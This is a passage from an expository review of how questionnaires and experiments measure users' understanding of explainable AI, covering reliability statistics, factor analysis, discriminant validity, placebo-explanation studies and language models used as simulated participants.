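Another 20 crowdworkers described what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. The researchers used their answers and theories of uncertainty to divide perceived predictability into three facets. Epistemic predictability depends on whether the user has seen enough of the system's behaviour. Aleatory predictability depends on whether the system behaves consistently rather than at random. One can be high while the other is low. For example, someone who knows all about dice still can't predict the next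 roll. Effective predictability is the user's overall sense that they can tell what the system will do.

| Stage | Participants | Task | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item pool | None | The researchers wrote items from the theory and the crowdworkers' answers | 60 |
| Expert review | 6 researchers | Rate each item's relevance and clarity | 40 |
| First written interviews | 20 crowdworkers | Rephrase each item and explain the rating given | 16 |
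| Second written interviews | 5 crowdworkers | Comment on the revised items and answer labels | 12 |
| Rating study | 200 crowdworkers | Rate a fictional AI system | 6 |

Schuff and colleagues removed eight items as irrelevant and 13 as unclear, based on ratings by experts in AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. But experts are poor judges of how a lay user will read a sentence, and the team removed 15 more items after the first round of interviews.

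The interviews also revealed a fault in the answer scale. Some participants described a neutral opinion but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, so the researchers gave every point a verbal label. Statistical analysis of the ratings would probably not have revealed this fault. If every neutral respondent chose 5, the average would be too high, but the correlations between items could look normal.

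After the rating study, Schuff and colleagues dropped four items that nearly repeated others and one that distinguished less well between high and low scorers. They also dropped "I understand the system well enough to predict how it behaves" because it did not fit neatly into any of the three facets. The only other item that still mentioned understanding was one of the four near-repeats. Each decision was reasonable, but as a result no item in the final scale mentions understanding. The closest is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", which counts towards aleatory predictability, although knowing the reasons for a decision seems different from finding the system consistent. A high score is therefore evidence that a system seems predictable to the user, but a claim that the user understands it would need further evidence.

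### The content validity ratio

Expert review provides evidence on test content. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to quantify it. Each expert rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio (CVR) is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do.

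Hoffman and colleagues used a version of this method for their Explanation Satisfaction Scale, whose items researchers often borrow to measure understanding. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the AI system, and the first item is about understanding the explanation. The other items cover topics such as sufficient detail, usefulness and knowing when to trust the system. The raters were 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Only three identified themselves as psychologists.

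Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers together with "essential" ones, which makes it much easier for an item to pass. Suppose 15 of the 35 raters call an item essential, 12 call it useful and eight call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio, which counts only the "essential" answers, is (15 − 17.5)/17.5, or −0.14, so the item fails. If "useful" answers also count, the ratio is (27 − 17.5)/17.5, or 0.54. Raters who chose among the three answers at random would produce an average ratio of 0.33 by this second method.

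The reported averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the group of raters. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the value an average should reach, but the averages for raters with doctorates and for self-described researchers were both 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues still treat the results as reasonably high agreement. They also improved the scale by removing an item about irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing because agreeing with it counted against the explanation.

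In the rest of the validation, only eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.08). The printed test statistic, F = 0.455, does not match that p-value and is probably a typo for 4.55.

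Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues' 2026 judgement that it had not been psychometrically validated seems more accurate. The raters judged whether the items suited a satisfaction scale, and the comparison of explanations suggests that the scale can detect very poor ones. Neither tests whether users who score highly understand the AI system better than users who don't.

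### Cronbach's alpha

Most developers report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from a single sitting by looking at how far the items vary together. For a questionnaire with k items:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is simply the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the total varies much more than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. When all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation, r:

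alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The six items of the predictability scale had an average correlation of 0.804, which gives the reported alpha of (6 × 0.804)/(1 + 5 × 0.804) = 0.961. For an eight-item scale, Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between items. By the same formula, that correlation implies an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

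Alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.956 for 18 items, which requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the six predictability items.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one attribute either. A questionnaire might have 18 items, nine about how clear an explanation is and nine about how useful it is. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.80 and items on different topics at 0.30, the average correlation is about 0.54 and alpha is still about 0.95. Anyone who saw only the alpha might report a single score for two weakly related attributes.

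Alpha can also exceed the true reliability because it assumes that the errors in different items are unrelated. A respondent's tendency to tick "agree" raises all of their answers, and the formula counts this shared error as part of the true score.

Finally, like reliability in general, alpha is lower when people's scores differ less. In their second study, which used a classifier of restaurant reviews, Schuff and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.874 for the same six items. The published figures imply that the scale was almost as precise as in the first study, with the error variance of the average score rising only from about 0.09 to 0.10. The total variance, however, fell from about 2.4 to 0.8. In the first study, the researchers had deliberately shown people systems that differed greatly in predictability, which made the scores easier to tell apart.

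### One factor or three

Alpha does not show how many attributes the answers seem to reflect, so researchers use factor analysis to examine this. They try to account for the correlations among many items with a few unobserved factors. In exploratory factor analysis, they use the data to work out the number of factors and which items go with each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify a structure in advance, calculate the correlations it implies, and check how closely these match the observed ones. An item's loading is a measure of how strongly it reflects its factor.

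Schuff and colleagues compared a model with a single predictability factor to one with a separate factor for each of the three facets. Both fitted very well, scoring 0.997 and 0.999 respectively on the comparative fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Adding factors nearly always improves fit a little, so they also compared the models on two criteria that penalise extra complexity, and the single-factor model did better on both. A standard test of the difference in fit, calculated from the published fit statistics, gives p = 0.14, which is no real evidence for the additional factors.

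The correlations between the three subscales support the same conclusion. They range from 0.876 to 0.901, but random error in the scores lowers them. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two subscales' reliabilities corrects for this. The corrected values lie between 0.97 and 1.01, so the subscales ranked people almost identically apart from error. The three-factor model also produced a slightly negative estimate, −0.09, for the variance unique to effective predictability. A variance can't be negative, and such estimates often appear when a model contains more factors than the data can distinguish.

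Schuff and colleagues recommend a single average score for general use but keep the three facets for cases where the facets should differ, such as long-standing users of an erratic system. Their own rating study could have shown such a difference. Each of the 200 raters saw one of five versions of a fictional system that sorts coloured shapes into class A or class B. The versions differed in how many examples they showed and how consistently the system treated identical shapes. The raters predicted the class of three shapes and then filled in the scale. The abstract task prevented them from relying on prior knowledge.

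Average scores for the most and least predictable versions differed by about two points on the seven-point scale. The version accounted for a quarter of the variance in scores, and six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly. These differences are better evidence than alpha because they connect the ratings to something outside the questionnaire. But the three subscales distinguished the same versions as the total score. If they measured separate facets, one would expect extra examples to raise mainly epistemic predictability, and inconsistent outputs to lower mainly aleatory predictability. For now, the evidence supports reporting one score, though the three facets are useful for writing items.

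### Other questionnaires for explainable AI

Other developers wanted to measure different things. Wijekoon and colleagues set out to evaluate a user's whole exchange with an explanation system, such as a conversation with several questions and answers. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for testing, before a model is built, whether people understand its inputs, such as "credit score". *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) presents a questionnaire about the quality of explanations. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) presents scales for measuring how transparent a technology seems and how transparent users want it to be. The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA),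 by Tim Schrills and colleagues, is the most similar to the predictability scale.

| Questionnaire | Intended to measure | Sample | Structure | Reliability | Checked against users' performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEQ (Wijekoon and colleagues) | Quality of the experience of being given explanations | 13 experts, 238 raters | 18 items, one main factor, four assigned dimensions | alpha 0.956 | No |
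| SIPA | Felt transparency, understandability and predictability | 200 raters in the second study by Schuff and colleagues | 6 items, two for each facet | alpha 0.852 | Yes, in the same study |
| Feature Understandability Scale (Rossberg and colleagues) | Perceived understanding of input features | 1,440 raters | 8 items for numerical features, 9 for categorical ones, two factors each | omega 0.84 to 0.92 | No |
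| Questionnaire by Vilone and Longo | Quality of explanations | Pilot study, then a revised version | 12 items, exploratory factor analysis | Judged reliable on alpha | Compared with quantitative metrics |
| TechTra (Hein and colleagues) | Perceived transparency and need for transparency | 191, 23 and 73 participants in three studies | Two scales of 10 items | alpha 0.87 and 0.93 among the 23 | Not intended to measure actual understanding |

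Omega, in the third row, estimates reliability, as alpha does, but it allows some items to reflect the factor more strongly than others, which is usually more realistic.

The quality of the evidence for the number of factors varies greatly between these questionnaires. Rossberg and colleagues split their sample in half, explored the factor structure in one half and confirmed it in the other. Two factors fitted much better than one. Wijekoon and colleagues found one dominant factor in the XEQ, assigned the items to four dimensions by agreement among themselves, and took high loadings as confirmation of all four. High loadings show that items belong with their dimension, but not that the dimensions differ, because items that all reflect one general impression would load highly on any dimension they were assigned to.

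Even a well-supported factor structure doesn't show that each factor measures what it is named for. The second factor in the Feature Understandability Scale is meant to measure whether people see why a feature is relevant to a prediction. One of its three items reads "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". A loan applicant may understand why a model uses postcodes but think it unfair, and her low score on this item would then be misread as a lack of understanding. Rossberg and colleagues had rejected a focus group's proposal to ask about fairness and bias because they did not consider these part of understanding.

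The same focus groups led the researchers to add the item "I know how a change in the feature's value would change the outcome". This item is the self-rated counterpart of counterfactual simulation and would be central to many accounts of understanding, but it is missing from the final scale. The researchers reduced the items based partly on their loadings and partly on judgments of their content and wording. The resulting scale is consistent but narrower than the idea they began with.

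Hein and colleagues also had to decide whether to keep items that correlated less well with the rest. They kept one about which personal data a product uses, because earlier research had shown that users care about this. They dropped both items about errors, which people may be unable to answer if nothing has gone wrong. Knowing what to do when an AI system fails is arguably an important part of understanding it, so researchers studying understanding would have reason to restore those items.

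### Telling one construct from another

A study that reports separate scores for understanding, trust and satisfaction needs evidence of discriminant validity. Researchers commonly use two checks, and one of them starts from the average variance extracted (AVE). This is the average share of an item's variance that comes from its factor. For standardised loadings λ on k items:

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

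An AVE of at least 0.50 means that the factor accounts for at least half of the variance in its items on average. The Fornell-Larcker criterion requires the square root of each factor's AVE to be larger than the factor's correlation with any other factor, so that a factor has more in common with its own items than with another factor. The Feature Understandability Scale meets this criterion. For numerical features, its two factors have AVEs of 0.70 and 0.76, with square roots of 0.84 and 0.87, and the correlation between the factors is 0.48.

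The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) works directly from the correlations between items. It divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale:

HTMT = mean correlation between A and B / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

Suppose a questionnaire has several items on understanding and several on satisfaction. The understanding items correlate with each other at 0.78 on average, the satisfaction items at 0.80, and items from different scales at 0.70. The ratio of between-scale to within-scale correlations is 0.70/√(0.78 × 0.80), or about 0.89. Researchers usually want a value below 0.85, or below 0.90 on a more lenient rule, so these scales are not distinct on the stricter rule. Because two satisfaction items correlate at only 0.80, an understanding item predicts answers about satisfaction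 almost as well as another satisfaction item does.

The three facets of perceived predictability would fail this check. The published coefficients imply that items correlated at about 0.81 within a facet and 0.80 across facets, a ratio of nearly 1. The whole scale may also be hard to separate from SIPA. The two correlated at 0.856 in the second study by Schuff and colleagues, or about 0.99 after correcting for measurement error.

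Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, ran both checks on measures common in explainable AI and reported a failure. They showed 166 participants six product reviews that an AI system had classified as genuine or fake. Each review came with two explanations, one highlighting words and one giving reasons in plain language. Participants said which explanation was better on 13 items covering understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load.

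Five of the six scales overlapped heavily, although each of the six looked sound on its own, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88 and AVEs from 0.59 to 0.79. The HTMT ratios among the five ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, so all ten pairs exceeded 0.85, and seven exceeded 0.90. Understandability and satisfaction overlapped most, correlating at 0.99, while the square roots of their AVEs were 0.84 and 0.87. Only the sixth scale, cognitive load, was distinct from the others, with ratios between 0.21 and 0.36.

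Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs separate in their analysis, arguing that each scale was reliable and its items agreed, and that earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually different and useful for design. Reliability does not show that the constructs are distinct, because five copies of one reliable scale would all be reliable. The conceptual argument is stronger, since understanding and satisfaction do differ in meaning, but this study's items were too poor to measure them separately. Naveed and colleagues accept much of this, since they call differences between the constructs provisional and rest their main conclusion on the general preference for plain language. Reporting one broad preference and a separate result for cognitive load would reflect their data more accurately than reporting six positive results.

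The format of the questions may have caused part of the overlap. Every item compared the same two explanations, and on most scales a participant who liked the plain-language version could keep choosing the same end. Only the cognitive load items required that participant to switch ends, because they asked which explanation took more effort. Anyone who failed to switch would have weakened the correlations between cognitive load and the other scales. Cognitive load may therefore look more distinct than it is, and the other five scales may look more alike than they are. Separate ratings of each explanation might give a different result.

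The understandability items may also not have measured understanding of the AI system at all. Naveed and colleagues based the plain-language explanations on how people judge reviews, and did not instruct the language model to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Participants strongly preferred these explanations on understandability, including on an item about making the AI's decision-making more transparent. Users can give an explanation such ratings because it matches what they already believe.

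### A trust questionnaire that did not fit

A scale that researchers have used for years can fail the same kind of examination. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a questionnaire on trust in automation, which they built by collecting and grouping words that people associate with trust and distrust. It has 12 items, some on trust ("the system is reliable") and some on distrust ("I am wary of the system"). Researchers commonly reverse-score the distrust items and average all 12, which assumes that distrust is the absence of trust.

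Scharowski and colleagues tested this single-factor assumption in 2025 with 1,485 participants, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. A single factor did not fit the data well, and the results favoured separate factors for trust and distrust. Averaging all the items can hide this distinction. A user who strongly agrees both that an AI system is reliable and that they are wary of it gets a middling score on those two items, as does a user who has no opinion on either.

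It is less certain that trust and distrust are two attributes. The distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and people sometimes misread such items or answer them more cautiously. This method variance alone can produce a second factor. Hein and colleagues left reversed items out of TechTra partly because such items can add their own variance. A scale of understanding that mixed "I understand how the AI decides" with "the AI's decisions confuse me" could split in the same way, and its developers would have to find out whether confusion is a separate experience or the split comes only from the wording. A factor structure may also hold in one group of users but not in another, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

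### What agreement among items can show

Suppose users rate their understanding of the loan model on six items, and the items correlate at 0.80. Understanding could produce that correlation, but so could general confidence or liking the chart. Any of the three would also produce a high alpha, a single factor and a large AVE, so no calculation on the six ratings can show which one the items measure.

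The same statistics are much better at ruling out interpretations than at confirming them. If the six items fall into two clear groups, a single score hides differences between those groups. If the items correlate with satisfaction ratings as strongly as with each other, there is no basis for claiming that a new chart improved understanding but left satisfaction unchanged. Low agreement among the items is harder to interpret, because it counts against a reflective scale but not a formative one.

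Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help show what it measures. Across the five versions of the shape classifier, for example, scores rose when the system was easier to predict. But clear and consistent examples make people more confident as well as better informed, so the higher scores could reflect either confidence or understanding. To separate the two, a researcher needs a case in which they move in opposite directions, such as a fluent explanation that misdescribes the loan model. If ratings rise while users' predictions get worse, the scale is measuring something other than understanding, even with an alpha of 0.96.

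## Evidence from controlled experiments

If a score measures understanding, it should change when understanding changes and stay the same when only the look or length of the explanation changes. Researchers can check both by randomly assigning people to different versions of an explanation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in education, effort and prior knowledge, so a difference in scores that is too large to be due to chance must come from the explanation.

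For the loan model, a researcher could give one group a correct bar chart and another group a chart with the bars for debt and missed payments swapped. The charts would look equally professional, but the second group would be less likely to learn how the model works, so it should score lower. A third group could get the correct chart plus a paragraph that only repeats that the model considered the applicant's details, and it should score the same as the first group.

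A score that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that changes. A small study can miss a real difference, so a large p-value is not evidence that two groups are equal. To argue that they are, researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about and test whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger. They call this an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test if they only want to rule out a difference in one direction.

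### Explanations that highlight the wrong place

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues varied how correct an explanation was while keeping its appearance the same. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who learned to predict whether an AI would put a curve in class A or class B. Each curve was a random line of 200 points, to which the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points long. The random line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to see which one mattered. A heatmap, drawn to resemble a feature attribution, highlighted the part of the curve the AI used for its decision. It did not reveal the class, so participants had to work out that a highlighted peak meant A and a highlighted valley meant B.

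The researchers simulated the AI with a rule they wrote themselves, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap would highlight. They slid the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, without changing its colours or smoothness. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, learning the answer after each one, and then for 20 test curves with the heatmap but without the answer.

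| Correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

People who guessed on every curve would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the two lowest groups did little better than guessers. For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen at all and whether they could rule out a fall of at least 10 points (two extra errors in 20).

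| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) | Fall detected | Fall of 10 points ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | No | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Yes | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Yes | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Yes | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | No | Yes |

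Forward simulation accuracy therefore changed with the content of the explanation. Baer and colleagues also see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. The comparison of the 70% and 55% groups is weak evidence for this. Since the 70% group scored only 54.4%, a fall of 10 points would have put the 55% group at 44.4%, well below guessing. A misplaced heatmap could hardly have lowered accuracy that far, so the test was almost certain to rule out a fall of that size. A better test of the threshold would use an easier task, on which people still did well at 70%.

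Among participants given fully correct explanations, some scored high and others stayed near chance, which the averages don't show. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the test curves. Someone guessing would have about a 0.6% chance of doing this, so luck explains almost none of these results. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. It is unclear why so many people failed with fully correct explanations. Six people in that group described only the heatmap when asked about the AI's rule, so some may never have looked at the curve underneath.

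### Predicting the AI without naming its rule

After the test, participants described in their own words what the AI used to tell the classes apart. Two coders compared the answers with the true rule and initially agreed on 86.5% of them. In the group with fully correct explanations, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly. But of the 23 people who predicted that well, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two named no pattern. In the group with 85% correct explanations, only eight of the 17 people who named the rule reached 80%.

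Some people who predicted accurately may have learned to associate certain shapes with a class without forming a rule, and others may have known the rule but described it badly. The coding of the descriptions was also imperfect, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. The choice of measure changes the result. With fully correct explanations, a researcher using predictions would report that 23 of 51 people understood the AI, while one using descriptions would report 14.

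Participants also rated five statements about the explanations. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Agreement therefore fell by about a third, while the margin of average accuracy above chance fell by 77% and 87%, from 19 points to 4.4 and 2.5. More than a third of the 55% group said they understood the AI, although only two people in that group could name its rule. This may reflect the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

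Ratings of the five statements correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlation with accuracy depended on the group. In the group with fully correct explanations, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, it was mostly close to zero, except for helpfulness, which reached 0.25 in the 85% group and 0.22 in the 55% group.

Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. But in the 70% and 55% groups, accuracy was mostly luck, which no rating can correlate with. The 85% group is more interesting because its accuracy varied more. With 51 people, though, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.28 either way, so the difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

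### Explanations without new information

One way to test a measure of understanding is to give people a placebic explanation, which looks informative but tells them nothing new. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. If the measure is valid, people who read a placebic explanation should score no higher than people who read none, and lower than people who read a useful one.

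Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks. When participants made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, an AI assistant recommended a better one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was:

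score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Two moves in 32 seconds, for example, give 1/√64, or 0.125. On the test puzzles, the average score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. Ratings of the practice section, the assistant and the explanations' power to explain did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21).

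This evidence is fairly weak. Excluding unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts cut the test sample from 97 people to 70. Because these exclusions depended on how people performed, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Each remaining person contributed about three puzzles, and if the analysis treated these as independent, the p-value is too small. The score also rewards speed, which is not the same as understanding. In the practice section, people given explanations that taught them nothing outscored people given no explanation (p = 0.024).

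*Beyond Satisfaction*, a larger study by the same researchers, recruited 189 people through the online platform Prolific. Participants decided at what age hypothetical people should claim their US Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice scenarios, they saw the best ages. One group received no explanation. A second group received an empty explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring a person the most in the long run. The third group also learned the reason, for instance that people who live long should claim late because their monthly payments will be higher. All three groups then completed ten new scenarios without explanations.

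Test answers were off by 2.52 years on average with useful explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. The table compares useful with empty explanations. The effect size for test error was calculated from the published averages and test statistic, and the study reports the other effect sizes.

| Measure | Advantage of useful explanations, in standard deviations | p-value for a difference | p-value for equivalence |
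|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.60 | 0.0025 | Not significant |
| Rated explanatory power | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.416 |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.23 | 0.451 | 0.253 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.04 | 0.843 | 0.048 |

The test separated useful explanations from empty ones, while satisfaction with the agent was the same for both to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But items such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" are not a plausible measure of understanding. The ratings of explanatory power come closest, since they include a statement that the explanations helped the participant understand the scenarios. The study did not establish whether these ratings differed between useful and empty explanations or were equivalent. If the true difference were 0.30 standard deviations, a study with 63 people per group would miss it more often than not. These ratings may therefore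 respond to content, but more weakly than the test does.

The test also passed the other half of the check, because errors with empty explanations and with no explanations were equivalent to within half a year (p = 0.036). The researchers had expected people given empty explanations to be more satisfied than people given none, but this did not happen in either study. In these experiments, the ratings were insensitive to useful content, but empty text did not inflate them.

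The two studies collected separate data, using different tasks and recruitment platforms, but they share researchers and most of their design, so the second is not an independent replication. Both tested how well people learned chess or pension rules from an AI, which is evidence of understanding the AI only to the extent that the AI follows those rules.

### Right answers without understanding

Even when better explanations raise scores on a test, people who understood nothing may still get answers right. For example, they can guess or recognise the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

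*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* tested how well 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers understood FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a job-matching algorithm treats different groups. The researchers found no validated test for this purpose, so they wrote nine items worth 12.5 points in total. Factual questions made up 16% of the points. Simulation questions, such as what happens to the overall fairness score when one of its components worsens, made up 36%, and questions that asked for an explanation in the participant's own words made up 48%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty after a pilot and added an "I don't know" option to the multiple-choice items. Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the written answers, with substantial agreement, and one then scored the rest.

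One concept, "impact ratio", appeared in both a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one. It compares how often the algorithm suggests a vacancy to one group and to the most privileged group. Participants first chose the term's meaning, then explained it themselves with the multiple-choice options still visible. Before using the dashboard, 40 of the 70 chose the right option, but 16 of these 40 scored zero on the explanation.

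Guessing probably accounts for about half of those 16. Another 26 people chose one of the three wrong options, and if they were all guessing at random among the four, about nine more guessers (26/3) would have chosen the right one. The rest of the 16 may have recognised the definition without being able to explain it, or not bothered to write a proper answer. Conversely, 11 of the 30 people who did not choose the right option earned full marks for their explanation. Multiple choice therefore suggested that more people understood the term than the written explanations did, and the two measures often disagreed about which people understood it.

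The median score on the whole test rose from 39.6% before participants used the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards. The study had no group that took the test twice without using the dashboard, so it cannot show whether people learned from the dashboard or from the test. Self-rated understanding correlated more strongly with how familiar people already felt with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their score on the second test (0.26).

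Participants can also succeed at a task by reading the answer off the display. In one task, 42 of 70 participants correctly identified the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Neither test scores nor self-ratings predicted success, and the only significant predictor was time spent on the task. The researchers suggest that because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, participants can find them without understanding the metrics. Of the 28 who did not succeed, 14 gave unclear answers, mostly naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. They may have misread the question, so their failures are weak evidence of poor understanding.

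Prior knowledge is a third way to score well without understanding the explanation, and researchers can detect it by including cases in which the AI is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for an AI that identifies birds, scored separately whether participants predicted the AI's answer and whether they picked the true species. If the AI is right on 90% of the pictures, a birdwatcher who ignores the explanations and always names the true species will predict all of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using curves that nobody had prior knowledge about. But their simulated AI never made a mistake, so the test could not distinguish participants who learned to classify the curves from those who learned how the AI classified them.

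### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of participants. The model reads an explanation and predicts the AI's output, and researchers use its accuracy to estimate how well people would understand. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, and uses the improvement in predictions to approximate how useful the explanations would be to humans.

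Experiments sometimes give similar results for language models and people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked both to predict how an AI would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. They told the human participants to predict the AI's answer and not give their own. Seeing the AI's explanation improved both groups' predictions. A weaker language model gained about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger model already predicted well without the explanation. The measured benefit of the same explanations can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on the reader. The language models could also decline to answer, so part of their gain may have come from declining less often.

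Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can do well without any explanation. The models predicted how an AI had classified texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The AI had classified half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a model that always gave the true category would score 50%. Yet with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the models scored above 70% on several datasets. Even a model that matched every correct classification would need to match 40% of the mistakes as well to score 70%:

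0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Different AI systems presumably make the same errors on the same texts. Including cases in which the AI is wrong therefore reduces the influence of prior knowledge but does not fully remove it. Adding explanations raised most models' scores slightly, and the gains were clearer for categories that were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

Researchers can block this shortcut by hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another one. They wrote an "explanation" that only matched each label to its real name, for example Class_0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the AI classified texts, but it produced higher scores than every genuine method they tested because it revealed what the labels meant.

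Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo experiment with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers. The models judged the size of the error in an AI's forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, choosing from four options. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different week. None of these differences was significant. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation. It rose significantly to 3.95 with the real explanation (p = 0.002), and the rise to 3.90 with the placebo was borderline (p = 0.051).

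The accuracy result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it appears. In all three conditions the models also saw the figures that the explanations described, so the text had little to add. The estimates are also imprecise. When another experiment in the paper gave the models the same task and information, again without a written explanation, they scored 41.7% instead of 45.0%. That difference is larger than the one between real explanations and none. The result was clearer for forecasts based on corrupted data. The models flagged 30% of these as unreliable without a written explanation and only 15% with one.

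None of this shows how people respond to explanations. A language model may know far more about film reviews than a participant does, or follow a long explanation that a person would skim. When it reports a confidence of 4 out of 5, it may not have any feeling of understanding. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot substitute for people in scenarios too far from their training data. Those scenarios could include an unfamiliar explanation of an unfamiliar AI.

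Using language models to simulate participants is especially risky in placebo studies, where the expected result is often no difference. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated study could therefore easily show a benefit from empty explanations that do nothing for real users.

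Hullman and colleagues accept using language models as simulated participants for exploring ideas and improving designs. For firm claims about people, they recommend collecting some human data and using it to correct the simulated results. In the simplest version, a researcher measures the average gap between simulated and human scores on a shared set of cases, then subtracts it from the simulated average on a larger set. If simulated participants average 78% on the shared cases and people average 62%, the gap is 16 points. If the simulated average on the larger set is 80%, the corrected estimate is 64%. This works only if the shared cases are representative of the larger set.

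The shortcuts that language models find are useful for checking a test. If a model predicts 70% of the loan decisions from the applicants' files alone, a person with similar knowledge could too. The researcher should then replace the files, or at least include a group of human participants who never see the explanation.

### Differences between groups and between people

Even a well-run experiment shows only that a score responds to understanding on average. It does not show that the people with higher scores understand more. Suppose each user's score on the loan test is the sum of two unrelated things:

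score = understanding + skill at reading charts

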